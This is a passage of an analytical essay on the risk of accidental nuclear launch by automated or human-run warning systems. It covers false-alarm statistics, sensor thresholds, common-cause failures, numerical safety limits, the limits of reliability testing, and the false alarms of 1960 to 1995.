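The choice of what to count has a large effect on any estimate of risk. If each event carries a chance *q* of causing a mistaken launch, and the events are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in *n* events is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The table sets *q* at one in a million, purely as an illustration, and applies it to each count.

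| Events counted | Number in 18 months | Number per year | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 3,703 | about 2,470 | 0.25% | 12% |
| Conferences on possible threats | 147 | 98 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 2.7 | 0.0003% | 0.01% |

Nobody has measured the chance that a conference would end in a mistaken launch. For routine conferences with people in charge, one in a million is probably far too high, since many concerned only a sensor adjustment. The top row is more relevant to a machine that launches by itself, which would have to classify every one of these events correctly, including those an officer dismisses without effort. To keep the risk over 50 years below one in 1,000, the machine could make a fatal error in no more than about one event in 120 million.

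The number of events can also change quickly. In the NORAD figures Marsh gives, routine conferences rose from 1,009 in 1978 to 3,815 in 1980, and conferences on possible threats increased every year, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. She attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors that needed testing, more Soviet missile tests, and new rules on when to hold a conference. None of these means war was becoming more likely, and there were no threat assessment conferences from 1981 to 1983. But if a machine with a fixed error rate per event had been making the decision, its yearly risk of error would have risen with the number of events.

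Bläsius claims that an event whose probability always stays above zero must eventually happen. The same formula gives an estimate of how long that could take. At 0.25 percent a year, the cumulative chance of a mistaken launch passes 50 percent after about 280 years. If two states each ran that risk independently, the chance that at least one would launch by mistake within 50 years would be about 22 percent.

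The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that every event carries the same risk. Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch is one in 10 million in calm periods and one in 10,000 during a crisis, and that 1 percent of events happen in crises. The average risk is still about one in a million, but crises account for nine-tenths of it. Someone who studied only the calm periods would underestimate the average risk by a factor of 11.

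### Moving the threshold

Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm is one way to reduce false alarms. A sensor measures quantities such as the brightness and size of a signal, which, bidt notes, can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, so somebody has to choose the point at which a reading counts as a missile.

Bläsius's 2026 book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg*, uses two standard measures from computer science to explain the consequences. As Marischka summarises them, recall is the share of all the items sought that the system finds, and precision is the share of the items it finds that are correct. Moving the threshold improves one measure and worsens the other. In the Bayes example, recall was 99 percent and precision about 1 percent.

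The next table shows what happens when the designers of that system move its threshold. It assumes that the system gives every interval a score and that the scores for quiet intervals and for attacks form two bell curves of equal width. The base rate is still one attack in 100,000 intervals.

| False alarms in quiet intervals | Attacks missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
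| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | 25% | 88% |
| 1 in 10 million | 41% | 98% |

If the system is set to miss only one attack in 1,000, then 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. If it is set so that an alarm is 98 percent likely to be real, it misses about four attacks in ten. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A state with submarines that can retaliate later can accept the setting in the bottom row of the table. A state that expects to lose all its missiles in a first strike will want a setting from higher up the table, where most alarms are false.

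A better detector can reduce both kinds of error, although Marsh writes that the trade-off between them is unavoidable. If new sensors moved the two bell curves one standard deviation (the usual measure of a curve's width) further apart, the system in the bottom row would miss 11 percent of attacks instead of 41 percent, with no increase in false alarms.

The bottom rows are also the least reliable, because they depend on the extreme end of the bell curve for quiet intervals. In practice, unforeseen events produce readings in that range. Borning reports that in October 1960 an American radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the warning system reported a massive missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A bell curve fitted to ordinary readings would have made such a signal seem almost impossible.

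Operators can set a low threshold for calling a conference and a much higher one for launching missiles, which is roughly how the American stages worked. Hart and Goldwater described balancing the risk of missing a launch against the risk of flooding officers with irrelevant information as a continuing problem at the lowest stage. Having several stages makes this balance easier, provided that each adds information the previous one lacked. If officers at a later conference only look at the same reading again, they are likely to repeat the same mistake.

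### When two checks fail together

The American system gets its new information mainly by checking satellite warnings against ground radar, a method officials call "dual phenomenology". The Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, describes a US Strategic Command instruction that uses this method to determine the threat level of a possible missile launch.

A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable if the two sensors fail independently. Suppose each raises a false alarm in one quiet interval in 1,000. Both will do so in the same interval only once in a million. With the earlier detection rate and base rate, an attack is 1 percent likely after an alarm from one sensor and 91 percent likely after alarms from both.

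Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors at once. Each sensor still gives a false alarm once in 1,000 intervals, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. The shared cause produces a double false alarm once in 10,000 intervals, and the remaining false alarms coincide by chance only about once in 1.2 million. In total, a double false alarm occurs about once in 9,900 intervals, roughly 100 times as often as it would if the sensors' false alarms were independent. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent.

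Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Better components do little to prevent it. If each sensor's independent failures became ten times rarer, double false alarms would still occur about once in 10,000 intervals. A third sensor exposed to the same cause would not help much either. Engineers have to remove the shared cause or add a check that it cannot affect.

Two independent sensors can still send their results through the same faulty equipment. Hart and Goldwater traced the June 1980 alerts to a chip in a machine that turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages for the other command posts. The satellites and radars were working properly. The other posts could compare NORAD's messages with data they received directly from the satellites and from the coastal radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles. But they received data from every other warning sensor only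 through NORAD, so all four command posts depended on one source for that data, regardless of how many officers reviewed it.

Bläsius and Siekmann argue that officials cannot count on having several independent sources to check an alarm, because manoeuvrable missiles and electronic jamming may prevent some sensors from detecting an attack. A sensor that detects nothing is therefore weaker evidence that the alarm is false. Suppose a satellite alarm is 1 percent likely to be real and the radar then detects nothing. If the radar detects 99 percent of missiles, the chance of an attack falls to about one in 10,000. If it detects only half, the chance falls only to about one in 200.

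### From one year to 19,467 years

Marsh tried to calculate how much the two-sensor rule reduces the risk of accidental war. She compared two policies, both forms of launch on warning as defined at the start. Under the policy she calls "launch-on-warning", the president may act on one kind of sensor, while under "launch-under-attack" he needs two kinds.

Marsh treats the six threat assessment conferences from 1978 to 1983 as one false alarm a year. If the president launched on a single sensor's warning each time, the expected wait for an accidental nuclear war would be one year. Marsh calls this a lower bound, because a president might well hesitate until the alarm had passed.

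With two sensors, a mistaken launch requires a second false alarm to overlap the first for long enough to launch missiles. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes and Marsh allowed three minutes for the launch, so the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of a second alarm in time is 27 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.00005, and the expected wait for such an overlap is 19,467 years. For missiles from submarines, where she allowed nine minutes for the second alarm to begin, the wait is 58,400 years. She considers these figures cautious because they count any two false alarms, including two from the same kind of sensor.

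Almost all the difference between one year and 19,467 years comes from the assumption that the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in 100 had a cause that also set off the other kind of sensor, the expected wait would fall to about 100 years. If one in ten did, it would fall to about ten years. Marsh had no data on how often this might happen.

The alarm rate is doubtful too. Hart and Goldwater's list does not support Marsh's claim that in every case the sensor site had no sign of a launch. A radar in Oregon raised the alarm of October 1979 when it detected a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and the alarm of March 1980 came from real missiles. The other two events on the list started in NORAD's computers and communications. A yearly rate that mixes all of these is a poor estimate of how often a satellite or a radar fails by itself.

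The assumption of independence is weakest in a crisis. Borning considered simultaneous false alerts from separate warning systems very unlikely "under normal circumstances", but he thought American and Soviet forces could come to behave like one interacting system. If a false alarm led one side to prepare its bombers, the other might detect the preparations and raise its own alert. The first side's sensors could then correctly detect this response, and officials might take it as confirmation of the original false alarm. Pentagon officials said they saw no rise in Soviet readiness after the peacetime alert of June 1980.

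The rules may change in a crisis. The *Appendix and Supplement* to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, describes American procedures under which one sensor system would then be enough for a high-confidence warning. Officials would also treat the loss of a sensor to a presumed attack as equivalent to detecting missiles. A broken sensor could therefore count as evidence of war when officials were most ready to believe it. The paper's model of a crisis between the United States and Russia gives an unresolved missile display conference the same weight as an event that would normally reach the next stage. The relevant yearly count for such a period lies somewhere between the 2.7 threat assessment conferences and the 98 conferences on possible threats.

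Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) also used NORAD false alarm data in *Accidental Nuclear War*, and reached a far more alarming result than Marsh. They estimated that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They saw evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into that policy if a crisis became serious enough.

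Much of the disagreement is about which events to count and how leaders would respond to them. In her thesis, Marsh criticised an earlier model in which Sennott and Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that war would follow if officials took too long to resolve one. Her objection to the count is reasonable for peacetime, when officers resolved nearly all of these events at the first stage. It is less convincing for a crisis, if officials would then accept a warning from a single sensor as proof. But the estimate of one crisis in two also depends on the president launching when time runs out, a choice no president has faced.

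RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Without measurements of how often the checks fail together and what leaders do when they fail, we cannot tell from NORAD's alarm counts whether disaster is likely to be thousands of years away or has an even chance of happening in the next long crisis.

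## Whether a very low error rate can be shown in advance

A government could decide how much risk of accidental nuclear war it will accept, and require its nuclear command system to stay below that level, even without knowing how likely such a war is. Saltini and Pan (2024) propose such a limit in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, using the example of a chance of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

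The limit would apply to the whole system of sensors, software and people, with or without AI. Saltini and Pan, both of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, took the idea from the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators explain it with the example of a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet, though the designer may choose a ripcord or an automatic device. States that pledge to keep a human in the loop instead fix the means and leave the level of safety unknown. Saltini and Pan think such pledges offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless the whole system also stays below a numerical limit.

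Officers and software would have to meet the same standard, so even a launch procedure run entirely by people would fail that standard if it were too dangerous. It is hard to show that any system meets it.

### An event tree for a false warning

Saltini and Pan want states to check their systems using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that lead to it. The cryptographer Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the method can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. He adds that it is much harder to apply to nuclear deterrence than to reactors or spaceflight.

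The analyst draws an event tree, which starts from one initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system produces false data about a threat. Backup systems may correct the data automatically. If they do not, human operators may catch the error by checking the original early warning data. If both safeguards fail, the false data become the basis for strike recommendations. Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so the numbers below are illustrative. The last row adds the president's decision.

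| Step | Chance at this step | How often events get this far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system produces false threat data | – | once a year |
| Backup systems fail to correct the data | 1 in 1,000 | once in 1,000 years |
| Operators fail to catch the error | 1 in 100 | once in 100,000 years |
| The data go onward and the president orders a launch | 1 in 100 | once in 10 million years |

This initiating event alone reaches the limit. The analyst must also draw a tree for every other initiating event, such as a faulty chip or a misread space launch, and add the results. Ten trees with the same result would total 1 in a million per year, ten times the limit. The state would then have to remove some uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

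Each chance in the table must also be the chance *given that the earlier safeguards have failed*. If operators relax because software has already checked the data, they might miss half of the remaining errors instead of one in 100. Mistaken launches would then be 50 times as frequent, about one in 200,000 years. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human behaviour and organisations' safety culture. They say reactor regulators therefore still require several layers of backup, whatever the calculated risk.

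### Limits for reactors and aircraft

The main precedent is a benchmark that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had by 1986, under which a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. According to an NRC policy paper (1998), the commission had proposed the figure only for further study, and its staff later ran into problems when they tried to turn it into a working guideline. Another NRC paper includes the instruction that safety goals apply to reactors in general and should not decide individual licences.

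In 1976 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed an earlier version of the figure, a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Saltini and Pan's example is ten times stricter, but for an accident that could kill tens of millions of times as many people. If the crash kills 100 people, the committee's limit works out to 0.0001 expected deaths a year per reactor. Keeping expected deaths at that level for an accident that kills eight billion would require a limit of about 1 in 80 trillion per year.

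In 1980 the committee also wrote that sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it hard to show that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It therefore proposed a separate limit on how often a melt leads to a large release. If the containment building fails in one melt out of 100, the two figures together give one large release per million reactor-years. Nothing comparable to a containment building limits the damage after a missile launch.

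Civil aviation has a stricter standard, supported by a better record. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. Engineers attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems and set a target of less than one such accident in 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that dividing this target among 100 possible failures, each able to cause a fatal crash, gives a limit of one in a billion hours for each failure. Airlines fly enough hours for investigators to see whether the overall target is realistic.

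Aviation regulators require more than a low probability of failure. The American rule, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure. A machine that could launch missiles after one wrong classification would arguably break the second requirement, however rarely it made mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules because nobody can determine the probability of the many situations that lead to an evacuation. It accepts specific design features or reliability tests instead (*System Design and Analysis*, 2024).

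The one-in-a-billion figure also leaves out software faults, as the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). The bodies that wrote the certification guidelines looked for a way to quantify software errors, found no method they could trust, and asked for good development practice instead. Aviation is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that engineers can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion error rate in decision-making software.

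Nuclear weapons also have numerical standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks* describes a 1957 report from Sandia, a weapons laboratory, on the acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. That probability concerns switches, wiring and explosives, which engineers can test by heating, dropping and burning them. They cannot similarly test how leaders would respond to a false report of attack.

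### Testing the whole system

The simplest way to check whether a system's error rate is below a limit is to run the system many times and count its mistakes. If the chance of a mistake in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a mistake, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred trials without a mistake, for example, show only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent.

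Suppose a machine that can launch by itself has to judge about 2,470 events a year, the number of routine missile display conferences around 1980. To keep the yearly chance of a fatal mistake below 1 in 10 million, it may make one in no more than about 4 in 100 billion events. By the rule of three, showing this would take some 74 billion realistic trials without a fatal mistake, or 30 million years of real operation. If the machine judged only the few most serious alarms, it would need about 80 million trials, but that many alarms would still take 30 million years to occur.

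People cannot be shown in advance to have a very low error rate either. Missile warning systems have operated for about 65 years without causing a nuclear launch. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above roughly 5 percent a year. Anyone who rejects a machine because its error rate is unverified should recognize that the error rate of the officers it would replace is also unverified.

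Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and then watches it run without failure for some period, should give it only an even chance of running without failure for the same period again. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion. A shorter test can support that expectation only if the observer was almost convinced beforehand.

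The developer's history could provide that prior conviction, but it does not help much. If a team's last ten systems all met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is far too high when the target is 1 in 10 million.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. Ten thousand copies running together would need 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten this enough, because the common bugs appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In one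 program they studied, the last bug that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

More cautious statistical methods require more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many failure-free uses a tester needs before being 99 percent sure that a program will handle the next 46 correctly. Under a standard set of starting assumptions, the answer was 4,602. When they kept only the assumptions an assessor could defend and took the worst case consistent with them, the number rose to 46,861. They also warn that even small correlations between trials can change the result considerably.

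Reliability figures can still be useful for software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at a British defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Measuring an error rate of one in 1,000, or even one in 100,000, is often realistic, but the proposed launch limit is many times stricter.

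### Testing the parts separately

An event tree seems to offer a way around this problem. It can be used to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 10 million years by multiplying several larger probabilities, so nobody has to observe the event itself. In the example above, 3,000 trials without a failure would support the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the backup systems, and 300 would support 1 in 100 for the operators.

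But the operators' 300 trials must be cases that the backup systems failed to correct. Since these systems miss one false report in 1,000, finding 300 such cases takes about 300,000 false reports. Testing the president's decision in the same way requires 300 cases that have passed both safeguards, which takes 30 million false reports. The rule of three gives the same number for testing the whole chain at once.

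Analysts can avoid the extra trials only by assuming that the safeguards fail independently, as Marsh did with her two kinds of sensor. But in a software experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of one program, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

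One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini argue that separately built programs can fail together on these inputs even if their builders shared no ideas. Software and officers could both misread an ambiguous missile track. Testers would easily miss these joint failures, which can be too rare to appear in any practical test but still common enough to push the error rate above the limit.

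According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators dealt with this through guidelines that let no one assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate equipment. Under the same rule, analysts would have to assume that a machine judging 2,470 events a year might launch by mistake about once every four years if it acted alone, so it could never qualify to do so.

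Such a ceiling is a policy choice. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken their earlier paper to set a fixed limit for all software. A reactor protection program of a few lines can support much stronger reliability claims than an air traffic control network can. Software that merges satellite and radar data to identify an attack is more like the air traffic control network.

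### What simulation can replace

Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so the number of trials is no longer the main obstacle. If each simulated alarm took a tenth of a second, 74 billion would take about 234 years on one computer, or roughly three months on 1,000. Butler and Finelli already accepted that testers could in theory verify a very low error rate for a system that receives inputs slowly but can process test cases quickly. A missile warning system that judges an event every few hours fits that description fairly well.

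The remaining problem is whether the simulated alarms resemble real ones. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini write that once massive simulation is feasible, confidence depends on the test equipment and on the "test oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer was right. The oracle is easy to build for a simulated alarm, because the programmer knows whether the script contains an attack, but nobody can be sure that the scripts cover everything that might happen in reality.

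Suppose the simulator leaves out one kind of natural event that occurs every 100,000 years, and the machine would always mistake it for an attack. The true risk is then at least 100 times the proposed limit, however many simulated trials the machine passes. To verify the limit, a simulator would have to include every kind of misleading event that happens more than once in 10 million years, at about the right frequency. Designers can miss even daily events, as in 1960, when the designers of the American radar in Greenland had not allowed for the rising moon.

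Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving their absence. Engineers can replay every recorded false alarm, combine faults that have never occurred together, and check whether a software update has brought back an old error. One fatal mistake in a realistic simulation is enough reason to reject a machine or send it back for repair. Simulation also allows a fairer comparison with people, since officers and software can judge the same cases. This would reveal differences in their common mistakes but probably not in their very rare ones.

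Machine learning makes test results harder to extend to other conditions. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) describes a program that played Atari games very well until researchers changed one or two pixels on the screen. If engineers train and test a warning program on the same simulator, a wrong assumption in the simulator will affect both the training and the test.

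Recent work on testing AI has not removed these difficulties. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, a January 2026 paper, states that machine learning violates two assumptions of ordinary software testing: that a program behaves the same way each time and that testers know the right answer. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) goes further, arguing that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the firm guarantees that safety engineering needs. This objection is strongest against proofs of correctness. A numerical limit on the error rate accepts some chance of error, so a probabilistic program could in principle meet it.

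A test result may also go out of date because a system's surroundings change. Kelly (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, works on revising confidence in a safety case while a machine learning system is operating. This is sensible for a vehicle that meets thousands of situations a day, but it would be too late if a warning system's first serious mistake started a war.

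### Errors in the analysis itself

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake, and for very small risks the chance of a mistake can matter more than the answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

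In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure.

With the same two chances, a system with an event-tree estimate of 1 in 10 million per year would have an overall risk of about 1.1 in a million per year, 11 times the limit. Those chances may be too optimistic for a nuclear command system. If one assessment in 100 missed a link between safeguards, and the true risk in those cases was 1 percent a year, the overall risk would be about 1 in 10,000 per year, a thousand times the limit.

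Serious errors are common enough to justify this concern. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten scientific papers in 1,000 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test that yielded 15 megatons when its designers had predicted four to eight. They understood the physics but had left one reaction out of their model.

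One parallel is a safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. It relied on a calculation, with an argument of about 30 steps, that put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give the argument a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The report had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low. The same caution applies, more weakly, to treating 65 years without a mistaken launch as evidence of safety.

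One objection is that an unknown error might mean the true risk is lower than the estimate as well as higher. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. A second objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so *not* dropping it seems equally risky. A machine connected to nuclear missiles does have an obvious mechanism for causing a disaster.

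Independent analyses can reduce the problem, and Ord and colleagues recommend them, along with a separate team whose job is to argue that the system is dangerous. Secrecy would make this difficult for a nuclear command system, because few outsiders could see the design. Teams that used the same simulator or the same estimate of how officers behave would also probably make the same errors.

An event tree's result of 1 in 10 million is not credible when the uncertainty in the inputs is thousands of times larger. Defenders of numerical limits can fairly answer, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues, that risk managers always work with rough and disputed probabilities, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. This is a good reason to draw the event tree, even though it does not make the result credible.

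### Whether 800 expected deaths a year is acceptable

Suppose a state somehow showed that it met the limit. If an accidental launch killed all eight billion people on Earth, a risk of 1 in 10 million per year would amount to 800 expected deaths a year, far fewer than road accidents cause. Over 50 years, the chance of the catastrophe would be about 1 in 200,000.

Ord and colleagues note that the figure of 800 is a minimum in one respect, because it leaves out future generations and any extra weight people give to very large losses. It is too high in another respect, because many accidental launches would not kill everyone. The figure also covers only one state, and if all nine nuclear-armed states ran the same risk independently, the total would be about 7,200.

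The NRC's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is an exponent on the number of deaths, the 800 expected deaths count as more than 76,000. The committee also wanted operators to keep reducing risk below the limit whenever the cost was reasonable, up to $5 million for each early death avoided. At that rate, removing the remaining risk would be worth about $4 billion a year without the extra weight and more than $380 billion with it. Testing the machine cannot show which weight is right, although the choice changes the result almost a hundredfold.

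Whether an automated system is acceptable also depends on how dangerous the present system is. Saltini and Pan's broader goal is for AI not to increase the risk of nuclear war, which requires a comparison with the present system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even this modest requirement is often ambiguous. A new alarm system may give fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers, and its effect on safety also depends on how it presents information and how well its operators are trained.

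Saltini and Pan concede that states may find they cannot confidently calculate the risk, or that the lowest risk they can reasonably achieve is still too high for humanity to accept. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

A numerical limit is therefore more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. If an event tree gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year even on generous assumptions, the system fails. A result of 1 in 10 million, however, may only reflect the analyst's assumption that the safeguards were independent. States can also follow Littlewood and Strigini's advice to design the wider system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. For example, a state that rules out any launch before a nuclear explosion has occurred removes the last branch of the event tree, so false warning data alone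 can no longer cause it to launch missiles.

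## The record of nuclear false alarms

Nobody can stage a nuclear attack to test a warning system, but American, Soviet and Russian officers have had to judge whether several apparent attacks were real. Some of these alarms began when a sensor detected something harmless. In others, the sensors worked properly, but a computer downstream displayed a false attack. Officers can detect a computer error by checking the sensors, but they need other evidence when a sensor is wrong.

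### Harmless objects that looked like missiles

The American radar at Thule in Greenland had been in service for five days when it picked up the rising moon on 5 October 1960. The alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions followed of where the missiles would land. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same explanation.

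Popular versions of the episode are more dramatic than the official accounts. Borning's figure of 99.9 percent certainty also appears in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), where Wright notes that some accounts describe calm checking and others a "sense of panic". Neither official account mentions the percentage, the panic or the Soviet leader's visit to New York. If the official accounts are right, the deciding clue was the absence of impact points, which a program could have checked for as well as a person.

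Waiting would also have exposed the error. The radar searched the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower to the upper. The system gave about 15 minutes' warning, so a real missile would probably have landed by then. Believing the alarm would not necessarily have been fatal either, because commanders could have recalled any bombers they sent up.

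Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Passing vehicles and test equipment then set off alarms, and later so did satellites and their fragments. Engineers made another modification in July 1961 to deal with the satellites and fragments, but only to the radars in Greenland and Alaska. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of rocket for a missile from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts how the call woke William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom found it "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

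A scientific rocket caused the best-known alarm since the Cold War. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American researchers launched it from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its early path looked to Russian radar operators like that of a missile launched from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

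President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to his commanders. Some writers therefore call this incident the closest approach to a mistaken launch since 1991. Others doubt that one rocket in a calm year could have brought Russia near a decision to fire. The story depends largely on press reports and statements by Russian officials, so it is much harder to check than the American cases.

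### Attacks that existed only in the computers

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated Soviet attack when the test data reached the live screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter published by the Archive that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

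The false attack had the signatures of an all-out strike, according to Wright (2015), *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described the response in a secret memo to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. But SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed contradictions. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars showed none and the satellites had detected no launches. An emergency conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

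Accounts disagree about how far the alert went. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. Brown's account is the better evidence. He had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the alert, to a president who could ask for the logs.

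The timing is disputed too. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline gives the same figure for the time taken to conclude that an attack was under way. Brown's memo fits the first version much better.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a test facility outside the mountain for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. In the meantime, Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated any chance of a repeat. Less than four months later, on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice more entered the system as real, each time while a general was monitoring or supervising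 the test, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980).

The alarms of June 1980 came from a badly designed test message. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. They had the same form as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a chip failed, it began turning some of the zeros into 2s. Borning adds that the system used none of the standard methods for detecting errors in these messages. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown gave Carter a timeline for 3 June:

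| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The emergency conference ends |
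| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Borning's figure of three minutes and 12 seconds for the alert may therefore cover only the senior officers' discussion near the end. Bomber crews were on alert for about half an hour.

NORAD's own screens showed no attack because their data travelled by another route, and its staff had no display of what they were sending to everyone else. Officers at the other posts could see that the sensors had detected nothing. Brown (1980) says in *False Missile Alerts* that the appropriate people recognised the error within two to three minutes. Finding its source took much longer. Hart and Goldwater reported "an air of confusion" and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed the erroneous data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

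NORAD first changed its software to catch the error, but when the fault returned on 6 June, the new software missed it and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. There had also been a minor earlier incident on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. The numbers vanished after six seconds, before anyone acted, but a machine with authority to launch would have had time to do so.

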